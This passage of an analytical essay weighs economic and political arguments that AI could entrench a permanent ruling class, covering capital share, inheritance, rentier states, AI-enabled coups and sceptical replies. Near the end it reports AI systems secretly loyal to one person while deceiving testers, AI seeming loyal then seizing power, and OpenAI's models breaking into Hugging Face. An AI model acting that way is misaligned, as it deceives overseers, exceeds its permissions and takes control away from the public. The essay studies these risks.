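Trammell and Patel give two reasons to expect richer people to earn higher returns on their money. The first is that good investment advice costs about the same for a small fortune as for a large one, so large funds can afford more of it. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns. The second is that large investors can own companies that most people can't. Much economic growth comes from small companies that grow very quickly, and while these are private, only their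 founders, early staff and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The usual explanation is that companies now depend more on secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value and a firm can't explain to them without giving it away.

Fast-growing startups currently reduce the share of wealth held by old fortunes, because many founders weren't rich to begin with. Trammell and Patel expect that to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which people can own and leave to their children. Early investors would still profit from startups.

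Trammell was less worried about private markets in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He said private firms still make up well under 20% of the value of American companies above a minimal size, and he guessed that buying a slice of the whole economy will keep getting easier. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. But by the time a company goes public, the early gains have already gone to its founders, staff and private backers.

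### Fortunes that don't run out

If fortunes lasted, the faster-growing ones would have left a handful of families owning everything long ago. They didn't last, partly because heirs spent them or invested them badly. Patel suggests another reason in the interview: before index funds existed, it was hard for a family like the Rockefellers to grow its wealth even as fast as the economy, because a small number of companies produced most of the growth and an investor could easily miss them.

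Wages also give each generation a new start. Young people save part of their pay for retirement, and those savings pay for the equipment the next generation of workers uses. Trammell and Patel argue that this ends with full automation. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how rich the parents are, how many children they have and how much they pass on. Upbringing and talent would hardly matter. Anyone who squandered the family's money could never earn it back, nor could their descendants.

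For that reason, rich families would have strong motives to limit what their heirs can spend. Trusts that pay descendants without letting them spend the principal already exist and have become somewhat easier to set up. AI systems might also be better than human trustees at following instructions for a very long time. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way, since American law requires them to spend only 5% of their assets each year and Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher.

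Attitudes to risk also affect which owners end up richest. Suppose an investment gains 80% in a good year and loses 60% in a bad one, with equal chances. The average gain is 10%, but someone who puts in everything and has one year of each is left with 72 cents of every dollar. A very cautious investor avoids such losses, but their wealth grows more slowly than that of people who take moderate risks. The Kelly rule calculates how much to stake for the fastest long-run growth. If everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same assets, the people who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up with nearly everything. Trammell and Patel conclude that wealth will concentrate among those who start richest, save most, invest this way and bind their heirs to do the same.

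This part of the essay is the most relevant to whether a ruling class would last, and also the most speculative. It assumes centuries without a major war, expropriation or a change in what rich families want. AI may make such stability possible, as the essay suggests, but the essay doesn't show that it will.

### Countries without capital

Workers in rich countries at least share a government with the winners from automation. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) examines what happens to countries where the winners live abroad. Better technology always makes it possible for everyone to gain, because the same inputs yield more. In a free market, however, workers gain only if firms want to hire more of them at the old wage. If firms want fewer, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers, provided both live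 in the country. No system exists for doing this across borders, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would have the will to create one.

Many poor countries earn their income from cheap labour and natural resources, and AI may reduce the need for both. Suppose resource exporters together receive 10% of world income, and new methods cut that share to 5%. Their income falls unless world output at least doubles. So progress can make a whole country poorer in absolute terms, not just relative to others. Korinek and Stiglitz think that China may have developed far enough to be among the winners, but that AI could halt or even reverse the long catch-up of other countries.

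Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case, in which equipment no longer needs workers. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive when someone brought in modern equipment and know-how. In the extreme case, poor countries would lose that advantage, and income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country had per person at the start. A robot factory might well be built in a poor country, since it could be built anywhere, but the profits would go to its foreign owners.

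Countries that own natural resources can partly escape this, and American firms are building data centres in the Gulf partly because of its oil. But resources earn only about 5% of world income. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil field, their share of world income would probably not exceed roughly that 5% for a long time. They own much less, and foreigners hold about half of South Africa's resources, for example.

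In the interview with Patel, Trammell's main advice to these countries was to invest in AI early, either through a state investment fund or by subsidizing citizens who buy shares. He also saw value in retraining workers, in case full automation takes a long time. When returns are high, even small savings grow quickly. This is the most hopeful part of the economic argument for people who own a little, but it doesn't help people with no savings. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and most people in poor countries have far less to invest than the average American.

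### Where accumulation might stop

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but he disputes that it will go on to reach 100%. Investors add capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting, and he puts that reward at 3–5% a year. Once another machine would earn less than this total, people would rather consume, so the capital stock and the capital share both stop growing.

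With an elasticity below 1, the return eventually falls towards zero, so accumulation always stops somewhere. Above 1 it falls only to a floor, which the production formula puts at

A × a^(s/(s−1))

With A = 1, a = 1/3 and s = 2, the floor on returns is 1/9, or about 11% a year. If machines lose 5% of their value annually and savers want 4%, a machine must return 9% a year to be worth buying. Another machine is then always worth buying, however many there already are, and the capital share approaches 100%. But AI chips have lost value much faster than ordinary equipment, at about 30% a year according to one estimate that Trammell and Patel cite. That raises the required return to 34%, well above the floor, so this unlimited accumulation never starts.

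Between these extremes, the capital share settles at an intermediate level. When the elasticity is 2, that level is the floor divided by the hurdle, so a hurdle of 15% would give a capital share of 74%, and a hurdle of 20% would give 56%. Albrecht objects that the essay skips this middle region, where labour still matters, and he is right that capital can easily substitute for labour without its owners ending up with almost everything.

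He also notices that technical progress keeps returns up by making machines better substitutes for workers. But it also makes older machines obsolete, so owners need a higher return to make up for the lost value. A chip can work perfectly and still lose most of its value because a better one has come out.

Trammell and Patel could answer in several ways, most importantly that both productivity (A) and the weight of capital (a) will change. If productivity a little more than triples, the floor passes 34%. Automating more tasks should also increase the weight of capital, and a rise in a from 1/3 to 2/3 would alone bring the floor to 44%. Since they expect interest rates far above today's, they can reply that Albrecht uses values from past technology in a formula about a future economy.

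The 30% depreciation figure is also too high for the whole capital stock, because power stations, buildings and cables last much longer than chips. If chips were half of all capital and the rest depreciated at 5%, the average would be 17.5% and the hurdle about 21%. Chips also haven't been losing value as Albrecht describes. Patel says in the interview that an H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, even though much better chips have come out, because improved models have made an hour of computing more valuable. Rents could easily fall if chip makers overbuild. Cheaper replacements also mean that each dollar saved buys more equipment, which Albrecht lists among the things that could lower the hurdle.

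His strongest remaining point is that returns have to stay above the threshold forever, however large the capital stock grows. Robots need land, energy and minerals, and these will eventually run short. Trammell and Patel accept that natural resources would take most of the income in a world already full of solar panels and robot factories, but they think this is a long way off. Even then, the income would shift from robot owners to landowners, and workers wouldn't necessarily get any of it back.

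Whether the capital share reaches 100% may not matter much to the question of a ruling class. Suppose it stops at 70%, and capital is distributed the way company shares are among Americans today. The richest 1% would then receive 38% of national income from capital alone, compared with 18% if the capital share were one-third. That is less than "almost everything", but enough to sustain a very powerful elite. Workers would still receive 30% of national income, so they would keep some of the bargaining power that Harari expects them to lose.

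On policy, Albrecht thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers during such a transition, while Trammell and Patel think a global capital tax is essentially the only way to contain inequality.

### How much can people want from machines?

Trammell has since raised a doubt about his own conclusion. He told Patel that even if machines can make everything except what people specifically want from other people, the effect on the overall capital share is ambiguous. He gave the example of an economy with two sectors, ballet and everything else. Automation could make everything else so abundant that one more unit is worth almost nothing. People would then spend most of their money on ballet tickets, and a large part of national income would go to dancers.

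Something like this has happened with computing. Patel notes that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to work by the economist Chad Jones, because prices dropped faster than quantities rose.

Trammell still expects the capital share to rise, because machines will also make things that don't exist yet. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have reasoned that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell adds that the outcome "could go either way". Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who took part in the interview, said nobody has the data to settle the question, since economists have barely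 measured how much extra people will pay for a human to do a job.

The preferences of the very rich may alone determine how much income goes to workers. If most of them eventually decided they had enough machines and spent their money on chefs, tutors and performers, a good part of it would go to workers. But a few might want to keep expanding without limit. They would save the most, so in time they would own the most, and total spending would come to reflect their tastes. Imas objected that industrial tycoons have usually wanted admiration and ended up building libraries. Patel replied that they did so because they were going to die. Some billionaires fit each description, but the argument requires only a few who want to keep expanding, provided nobody taxes or expropriates them in the meantime.

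In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi says that the essay's conclusion follows from its premises by basic mathematics, but he also lists premises the essay leaves unstated. Humans have to remain the main owners of capital even when AI systems could invest it better, and someone has to respect their property claims, however large. A shareholder who owns no robots depends on whoever commands the police and the army to protect those claims.

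## The political argument: rulers who no longer need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police officers to follow orders, officials to run the state, workers to supply it and people to pay taxes. Any of them can refuse, so a ruler has to keep many of them willing to cooperate. The political argument is that AI could create a lasting ruling class by doing all these people's work, so that rulers would no longer need their cooperation.

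Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how this dependence restrains governments. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that treats people badly enough risks a mutiny, or a revolt that nobody will defend it against. Individual officers can refuse an order. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and tax offices rely on most people paying without resistance. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures may matter even more than elections. People tend to overlook them because no state has ever existed without them.

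Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the 80,000 Hours overview of power concentration. She told 80,000 Hours in an interview that labour is unusual among valuable things because nobody can seize it. That is slightly too strong, since slaveholders and labour camps did extract work by force, but they still needed overseers and guards to cooperate.

### Why elites shared power

In the nineteenth century most Western countries extended the right to vote, and redistribution on an unprecedented scale followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that ruling classes agreed to this to prevent revolution. They could have kept power and promised the poor money instead, but the promise wouldn't have been credible, because the rulers could stop paying once the unrest ended. Extending the vote was more convincing because it changed who would decide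 future taxes.

The timing of some reforms fits this theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

AI could weaken a ruling class's incentive to share power by making revolts less likely to succeed. Suppose that extending the vote would cost the class 30% of its wealth in taxes, while a successful revolution would cost it everything. If refusing leads to a revolt with a 50% chance of success, the class loses 50% of its wealth on average, so it does better to share power. If surveillance and armed drones reduce that chance to 10%, the average loss falls to 10%, and the class keeps power to itself.

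The argument applies most directly to dictatorships, whose rulers would have no reason to democratize if they had nothing to fear from popular unrest. Countries that already hold elections are in a better position because voting rights are hard to take back, partly because people would strike, protest and disobey. Even established democracies therefore rely to some extent on the pressure that AI might remove.

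### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about money. In their view, states and companies look after people because people bring in revenue and can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools, roads and fair courts because productive citizens pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies offered free meals and did their programmers' laundry because they badly needed programmers. If AI does the same work more cheaply, states and companies lose this financial reason to look after people.

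The argument is modeled on the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The government of such a country has to invest enough to get the oil out of the ground and to the port, but it gains little from educating citizens who aren't needed for that work.

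Not every oil state neglects its people, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each kept the same autocrat for decades, and from 1995 to 2014 each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

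Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to help rulers spot almost every threat in time. If they are right, Oman is a less reassuring example, because an autocrat with advanced AI would have less reason to act like its sultan and could more easily act like Equatorial Guinea's president.

Another of their examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weaker. They say it has $24 trillion worth of minerals but is among the five poorest nations. Those minerals are still in the ground, though, and in the passage they quote, the World Bank blames a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule. A country can be poor for those reasons whether or not its rulers live on resource income.

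Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, but AI doesn't run out. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. One sign to watch is where governments get their revenue. Oil brings in about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and a government that got a similar share from AI companies would have begun to resemble a rentier state. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

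They also argue against the hope that people will keep jobs that others want humans to do. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but a state with no use for educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools. This argument applies to jobs that depend on public money, but less well to Trammell's dancers, whose customers could be the rich themselves.

Drago and Laine, like Trammell and Patel, expect social mobility to end once AI has replaced workers, unless something changes these incentives. Powerful people would then owe their position to family history, such as an uncle who was on the technical staff at OpenAI, much as a powerful person in feudal times might have owed theirs to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field.

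### Three routes to extreme concentration

Hadshar's overview for 80,000 Hours describes three ways a small group could end up in charge: power grabs, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening.

A power grab is easier if it requires fewer willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large has to convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable. A small group with a huge AI workforce wouldn't have to, and it could expand much faster than an employer who has to find, train and coordinate people. Hadshar expects AI workforces to make money more useful for gaining power, since a rich person could get more labour by paying for more computing.

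Economic forces could concentrate power without anyone breaking the law. Governments that got most of their revenue from AI companies would have strong reasons to please them. More speculatively, one country or company might outgrow everyone else. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 50% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After 15 years it would produce about 99% of the total. At the same rates, a company that started with 1% would need about 25 years. But the leader would have to keep its advantage throughout, while everyone else had good reason to copy, tax or attack it.

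AI could also concentrate power by affecting what people know, though Hadshar admits that this route is the least studied. Companies and governments might hide what their AI can do, or events might move too fast for most people to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. Those with the best AI could run intensive, personalized campaigns to win over individual legislators. Nobody knows how well such persuasion would work, and people may be fairly good at resisting it.

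*Polarization by Design* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives one reason why cheap persuasion might harm democracy even if elections continue. It models an elite that needs majority approval under uncertain conditions. The elite benefits from a closely divided public, because a small push is then enough to produce a majority. The cheaper persuasion gets, the faster the elite moves opinion towards division. With two competing elites the effect can reverse, since each may prefer a united public that its rival would struggle to win over. These results come from a model rather than data from any country, but they suggest that it matters whether one group holds power or several do.

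Hadshar is most worried about power grabs, concentrated wealth and control over information occurring together. In the interview she imagines a United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties use biased AI systems from big technology companies to choose the candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Their wealth gives them control over the information that voters and parties see, which helps protect that wealth. If one of them tried to seize the state outright, hardly anyone could see it coming or organize against it. A successful power grab would bring more money and more control over information.

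### Coups that need few supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine power grabs in more detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry most about heads of state, military officials and leaders of companies that build frontier models, and they identify three things that would raise the risk.

AI workers could be loyal to one person. Human staff have many loyalties, including to the law, but a head of state might insist that AI systems in the government and the army put his or her orders first. AI systems could also appear to serve the public while secretly working for whoever had arranged this during their development. Testers might not notice, especially if the developer was technically far ahead of them. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, which would give them better strategy, persuasion and weapons research than anyone who might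 want to stop them.

All three matter because ordinary coups are hard to organize. Suppose each plotter has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. Ten plotters would keep the secret about nine times out of ten, but a thousand would keep it only about once in 23,000 attempts. Using AI workers that never reveal it would let a plot involve only a few people.

Forethought's analysis also describes how a regime could go from needing a few loyal people to needing none, which Harari doesn't explain. A leader could take power with human supporters and later replace them with machines. But the supporters would have a strong reason to refuse while they still could, because they would be helping to make themselves dispensable.

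These dangers depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields. The dangers from the two kinds of loyalty also depend on governments and armies having handed much of their work to AI. AI has become far more capable since Forethought published the analysis in April 2025, but no country has replaced its army with robots. Companies and governments can adopt rules and outside checks to prevent such coups.

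### Why such rule might not end

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why a regime built on AI could outlast every earlier dictatorship. They aren't equally convincing.

If AI replaced workers and soldiers, strikes and uprisings would lose their force, because people would have no valuable work to withhold and no way to fight the regime's machines.

A government run by AI systems could also go on pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator dies, whereas a human successor may want something different. But the systems would have to interpret those goals faithfully for a very long time, and everyone with access to the systems would be tempted to change the instructions.

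Finally, a regime that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. That requires one country to get far ahead of all the others. If two or more rival regimes survived, each would still have to worry about the others, although their citizens might be as powerless as they would be under a single world regime.

A ruler who doesn't need soldiers or officials doesn't need fellow oligarchs either, so the ruling class itself could shrink. Hadshar expects that internal struggles could leave a handful of people in control of an organization. A small group could remain stable if each member controlled separate AI systems and none could defeat the rest. Otherwise, the argument implies that one person would end up in control. Most of today's rich and powerful people would then lose out too, which gives them a selfish reason to help prevent this outcome.

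### What AI risk experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

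Power centralization scored 3.47 out of 5 for expected severity over five years, just below the highest score for any risk, 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%), and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective countermeasures. 23.5% of the experts named it among their top three concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

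The 18% estimate covers more than a permanent ruling class, since its category combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "Catastrophic" could mean authoritarian rule that nobody can undo, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a far smaller disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they surveyed AI risk specialists rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how likely the problem is, though it is good evidence that specialists take it seriously.

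### Would established democracies give way?

Norway is the obvious counterexample to the resource curse. It has a lot of oil and is one of the world's richest and happiest countries, with a state investment fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Its success isn't entirely luck. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

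Drago and Laine reply that few countries could copy Norway, which had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts long before it found oil. That is a reasonable warning for most of the world, but it is less persuasive about the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies and has held elections for more than two centuries.

The better reply is that Norway's government still needs its people. Oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, so most of the money comes from elsewhere, and Norwegians staff the police, the army and the ministries. Norway is evidence that a democracy can survive relying less on its taxpayers, but no country has tested what happens when the state can also do without its workers and soldiers.

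Voters might use their power before they lose it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. Kulveit and colleagues worry that redistribution would solve one problem but worsen another, because people who depended on the state for their income would have less influence over it. Pensioners are a good reason to doubt this, since they depend heavily on state payments and politicians are still afraid to offend them. Dependence becomes dangerous if votes stop counting, so whether they keep counting matters more than who pays people's incomes.

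Coups are extremely rare in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and few democracies have slid all the way into dictatorship. But past coup leaders needed many helpers, so this record is weak evidence about a fully automated state. Anyone who wants to rule through machines must first get through the years before full automation, when soldiers and officials can still refuse to help, and the record is much better evidence about that period.

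Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios. They include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that makes things better, so society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it happens, and believes the resulting conflicts could change or even reverse the course of events. The same criticism applies equally to the intelligence curse, since governments know about the resource curse and voters can read the same warnings.

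Kulveit and colleagues reply that even a population that sees the danger could feel forced by competition to go along, because a country that keeps humans in charge of its economy and army may fall behind one that doesn't. Both arguments are plausible, and the outcome may depend on timing. Resistance is most likely to work while workers and soldiers are still necessary, but people may see little need to resist until that has changed.

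### Would one developer get far enough ahead?

Several of the more extreme scenarios depend on one company or country building a huge lead in AI. The usual explanation for such a lead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate and the first developer to automate its research gets far ahead of its competitors.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents the case for expecting an intelligence explosion. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much to research as humans do, total research effort should therefore rise sharply, perhaps enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a rival six months behind would lack what used to be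 five years of progress.

80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback may be weak. There could be a low ceiling on how much AI research can be improved, or each advance could make the next one harder to find. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, but that alone doesn't determine whether the leader will pull further ahead. If competitors automate their research soon after the leader does, or copy its results through distillation, everyone may speed up together.

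Weak feedback would make it much less likely that one company could outgrow the world or hide its intentions from every outside expert. It wouldn't remove the intelligence curse, which could affect even a country with ten equally good AI companies. It also wouldn't stop a head of state from buying obedient systems from several of them. Forethought considers a single dominant developer much more dangerous than several, but doesn't think several would make a country safe.

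### Would the machines obey?

All these scenarios assume, as Harari did in 2018, that AI does what its owners want. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed that this assumption isn't safe, and a would-be dictator would have to trust similar systems with an army.

Unreliable AI should discourage some people from attempting a coup, but only if they can see that it is unreliable. Forethought distinguishes AI that is obviously unreliable, which few plotters would use, from AI that seems loyal while it pursues its own goals. A coup that relied on the second kind might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power for themselves. The public would lose its freedom either way, so unreliable AI is a poor safeguard for them.

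Elites could also lose control without any AI system disobeying an instruction. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that insist on human oversight, and governments come under the same pressure from rival states. Politicians would still pass laws, but would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Owners and ministers would keep their titles, but decisions would become too fast and complicated for them to check.

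If that happens, a human ruling class might last only a few decades. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the most important asset of one period didn't guarantee power in the next. The owners of AI companies, however, could lose power to systems they legally own rather than to other people.

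## The case that wealth and power will stay spread out

Several well-known sceptics of the idea that AI will create a ruling class still expect AI to matter as much as electricity. They doubt that its owners will be able to keep the gains, that everyone else will become useless, that the change will come quickly, or that today's property rights would survive it.

### Useful but not very profitable

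Airlines are useful and technologically advanced, yet they make almost no profit. The economist Noah Smith (2025) suggested in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* that AI could also make little profit, even if it works and people adopt it very fast. Another economist, Brad DeLong (2025), republished the essay with comments and called this the most likely outcome.

Suppose two companies have each spent $500 million on training equally good models, and each can produce a long answer for one cent. If the first charges ten cents, the second can charge nine and take its customers. They keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above one cent. Users then get nearly all the benefit, and neither company earns back its $500 million.

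Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, made a similar case in the New York Times. In the opening reprinted in RealClearMarkets' *It's Good That Competition In the AI Space Is Brutal* (2026), he says the leading AI companies have become fiercely competitive while many other industries have consolidated. The summary in the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong* gives easy switching and open models as part of the reason. Furman still thinks AI may need regulation to manage its risks.

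DeLong expects the established technology companies to keep newcomers' profits down. Google wants to protect its search business, and Microsoft its office software. If OpenAI ever looked like becoming the main way people use the internet, he thinks they would give away good-enough substitutes, as Microsoft did when it destroyed the browser company Netscape. That might prevent a new AI dynasty, but only by protecting the fortunes people have already made from the established companies.

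Research on earlier inventions supports the low-profit argument. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes a study by the economist William Nordhaus estimating that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. Their share was 7% in the first year and shrank by a fifth every year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on the invention. After ten years it was below 1%, while the public went on benefiting. Drug companies with strong patents can keep much more, while weather forecasters keep almost nothing.

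Nordhaus also used his estimate to explain the dot-com bubble. The value of computer, software and telecommunications firms rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if their owners could keep 90% of the gains from new technology. If they kept the usual share, the increase should have been about $400 billion.

But if AI created benefits worth $50 trillion a year, innovators' 2.2% share would be $1.1 trillion, enough to make a few hundred people extraordinarily rich. That share is also an average over a whole economy, and a ruling class would come from the innovators who kept more than average.

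The low-profit argument has a bigger weakness as a reply to Trammell and Patel. Nordhaus counted only the profits that competition removes, which are those above the normal return on an investment. Trammell and Patel are concerned with the normal return itself. If a thousand rival firms rented out identical robots, none could overcharge, but each would still earn the normal return on its robots. If robots did all the work, all the income would go to people who own robots or land. Competition would spread that income among more owners without giving any to people who own nothing.

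Smith has become less confident too. In *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* (2025), he argued that investors weren't paying prices that implied vast profits for AI companies, probably because they remembered that the companies would compete. He also thought that any move toward a world of a few "Robot Lords" and a starving majority would end in war long before it was complete. But in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (2026), he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead and might stay ahead.

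Smith's new reason is that some customers need the best model available. If attackers use the strongest model against a bank, the bank needs one at least as strong to defend itself, at almost any price. He expects the same in lawsuits, financial trading, fraud prevention and advertising. The airline comparison works only where a slightly worse product is good enough, as it is for most office work. He still thinks low margins are possible if progress slows and rivals catch up.

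### Jobs that survive better machines

Even if the owners of AI make a fortune, workers may keep some bargaining power. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith bases this argument on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain by specializing in the work for which they give up the least. As the blog Second Thoughts stresses, he assumes that AI is better than humans at every conceivable task, so his argument doesn't depend on rare and awkward cases that only humans can handle.

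A hypothetical town has one AI server and ten workers. It needs 20 tax returns an hour and can use as many research reports as it can get.

| | Reports per hour | Tax returns per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The server | 100 | 20 |
| One worker | 1 | 2 |

If the server does the tax returns, it has no time for anything else, and the ten workers write ten reports. If the workers do the tax returns, the server writes 100 reports. The town therefore gets 90 more reports by having people do the tax returns, even though the server does them ten times as fast as a worker.

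An hour of a worker's time saves six minutes of server time, in which the server can write ten reports. The worker could therefore earn up to the value of ten reports an hour, compared with the one report they could write alone. If the server became ten times better at writing reports, the limit would rise to 100. So better AI can raise wages, as long as there isn't enough of it to do everything.

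That condition can easily fail. Suppose companies can build and run as many servers as they like for $20 an hour each. If a server can do two tax returns in six minutes, they cost $2, so nobody will pay a worker who takes an hour to do them more than $2 an hour. Workers can still use comparative advantage to choose a job, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on the pay.

The workers also need food, which takes land and energy that servers could use instead. If those resources earn more running servers than feeding workers, server owners will outbid the workers, and the price of food will rise above the wage. Paul Crowley, whom Zvi quotes, asks why anyone would employ him if a model does everything he does for less than it costs him to eat.

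While chips are scarce, Smith's argument has some force. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a calculation by Patel. If one H100 chip could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times what it rented for when Patel wrote. At that price, a human engineer would still be worth hiring. But such rents would give chip makers a strong reason to make more chips, and if they made enough to bring the rent back to its earlier level, the engineer would be competing with a machine that costs about $17,000 a year.

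Having a job doesn't guarantee power, either. In the town with one server, the ten workers could receive anything from 9% to 50% of total income, depending on the price of a tax return. If they went on strike, the server would have to take over the tax returns, and the town would lose 100 reports an hour. Once the owner can add a second server, a strike would cost only $20 an hour.

### Slow change

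Factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with an electric power source, which didn't help much. The big gains came about 40 years later, once they realized that electric power could go wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar path. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. They describe four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them. They think the last stage takes decades, however quickly the models improve.

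A later guide in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after the essay, warns against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In an American survey, 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

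Unreliability is one cause of delay. In his keynote speech *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Arvind Narayanan describes two agents that both score 70% on a test. The first always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can give it those tasks without supervision. The second fails at random 30% of the time, so someone has to check all its work. Existing benchmarks didn't distinguish between the two. His team measured models released over about two years and found that capability had risen dramatically, but reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

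Some people in Silicon Valley talk about a "permanent underclass" and are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. He thinks this is a mistake, because if AI amplifies human work, they are wasting the best years in history for learning to use it.

By December 2026, events had contradicted several of the pair's more specific expectations. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That now looks too strong, because AI plays a growing role in the leading companies' research, though this falls short of complete self-improvement. In the 2026 keynote, Arvind Narayanan said language models seemed far from making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few cases in narrow fields. Language models have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In fairness to Narayanan, a computer can check a proof, and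 he did expect AI to do best where someone can verify the answer.

Their prediction about forecasting has held up a little better. They wrote that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at predicting events such as elections. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. But in a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026), ten professionals and the ten best bots were statistically tied. The professionals had been far ahead a year earlier, so the prediction may not hold much longer.

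The slow part of the theory looks much stronger. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct in five years, but there are now more of them. AI translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. In software, Arvind Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. People still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

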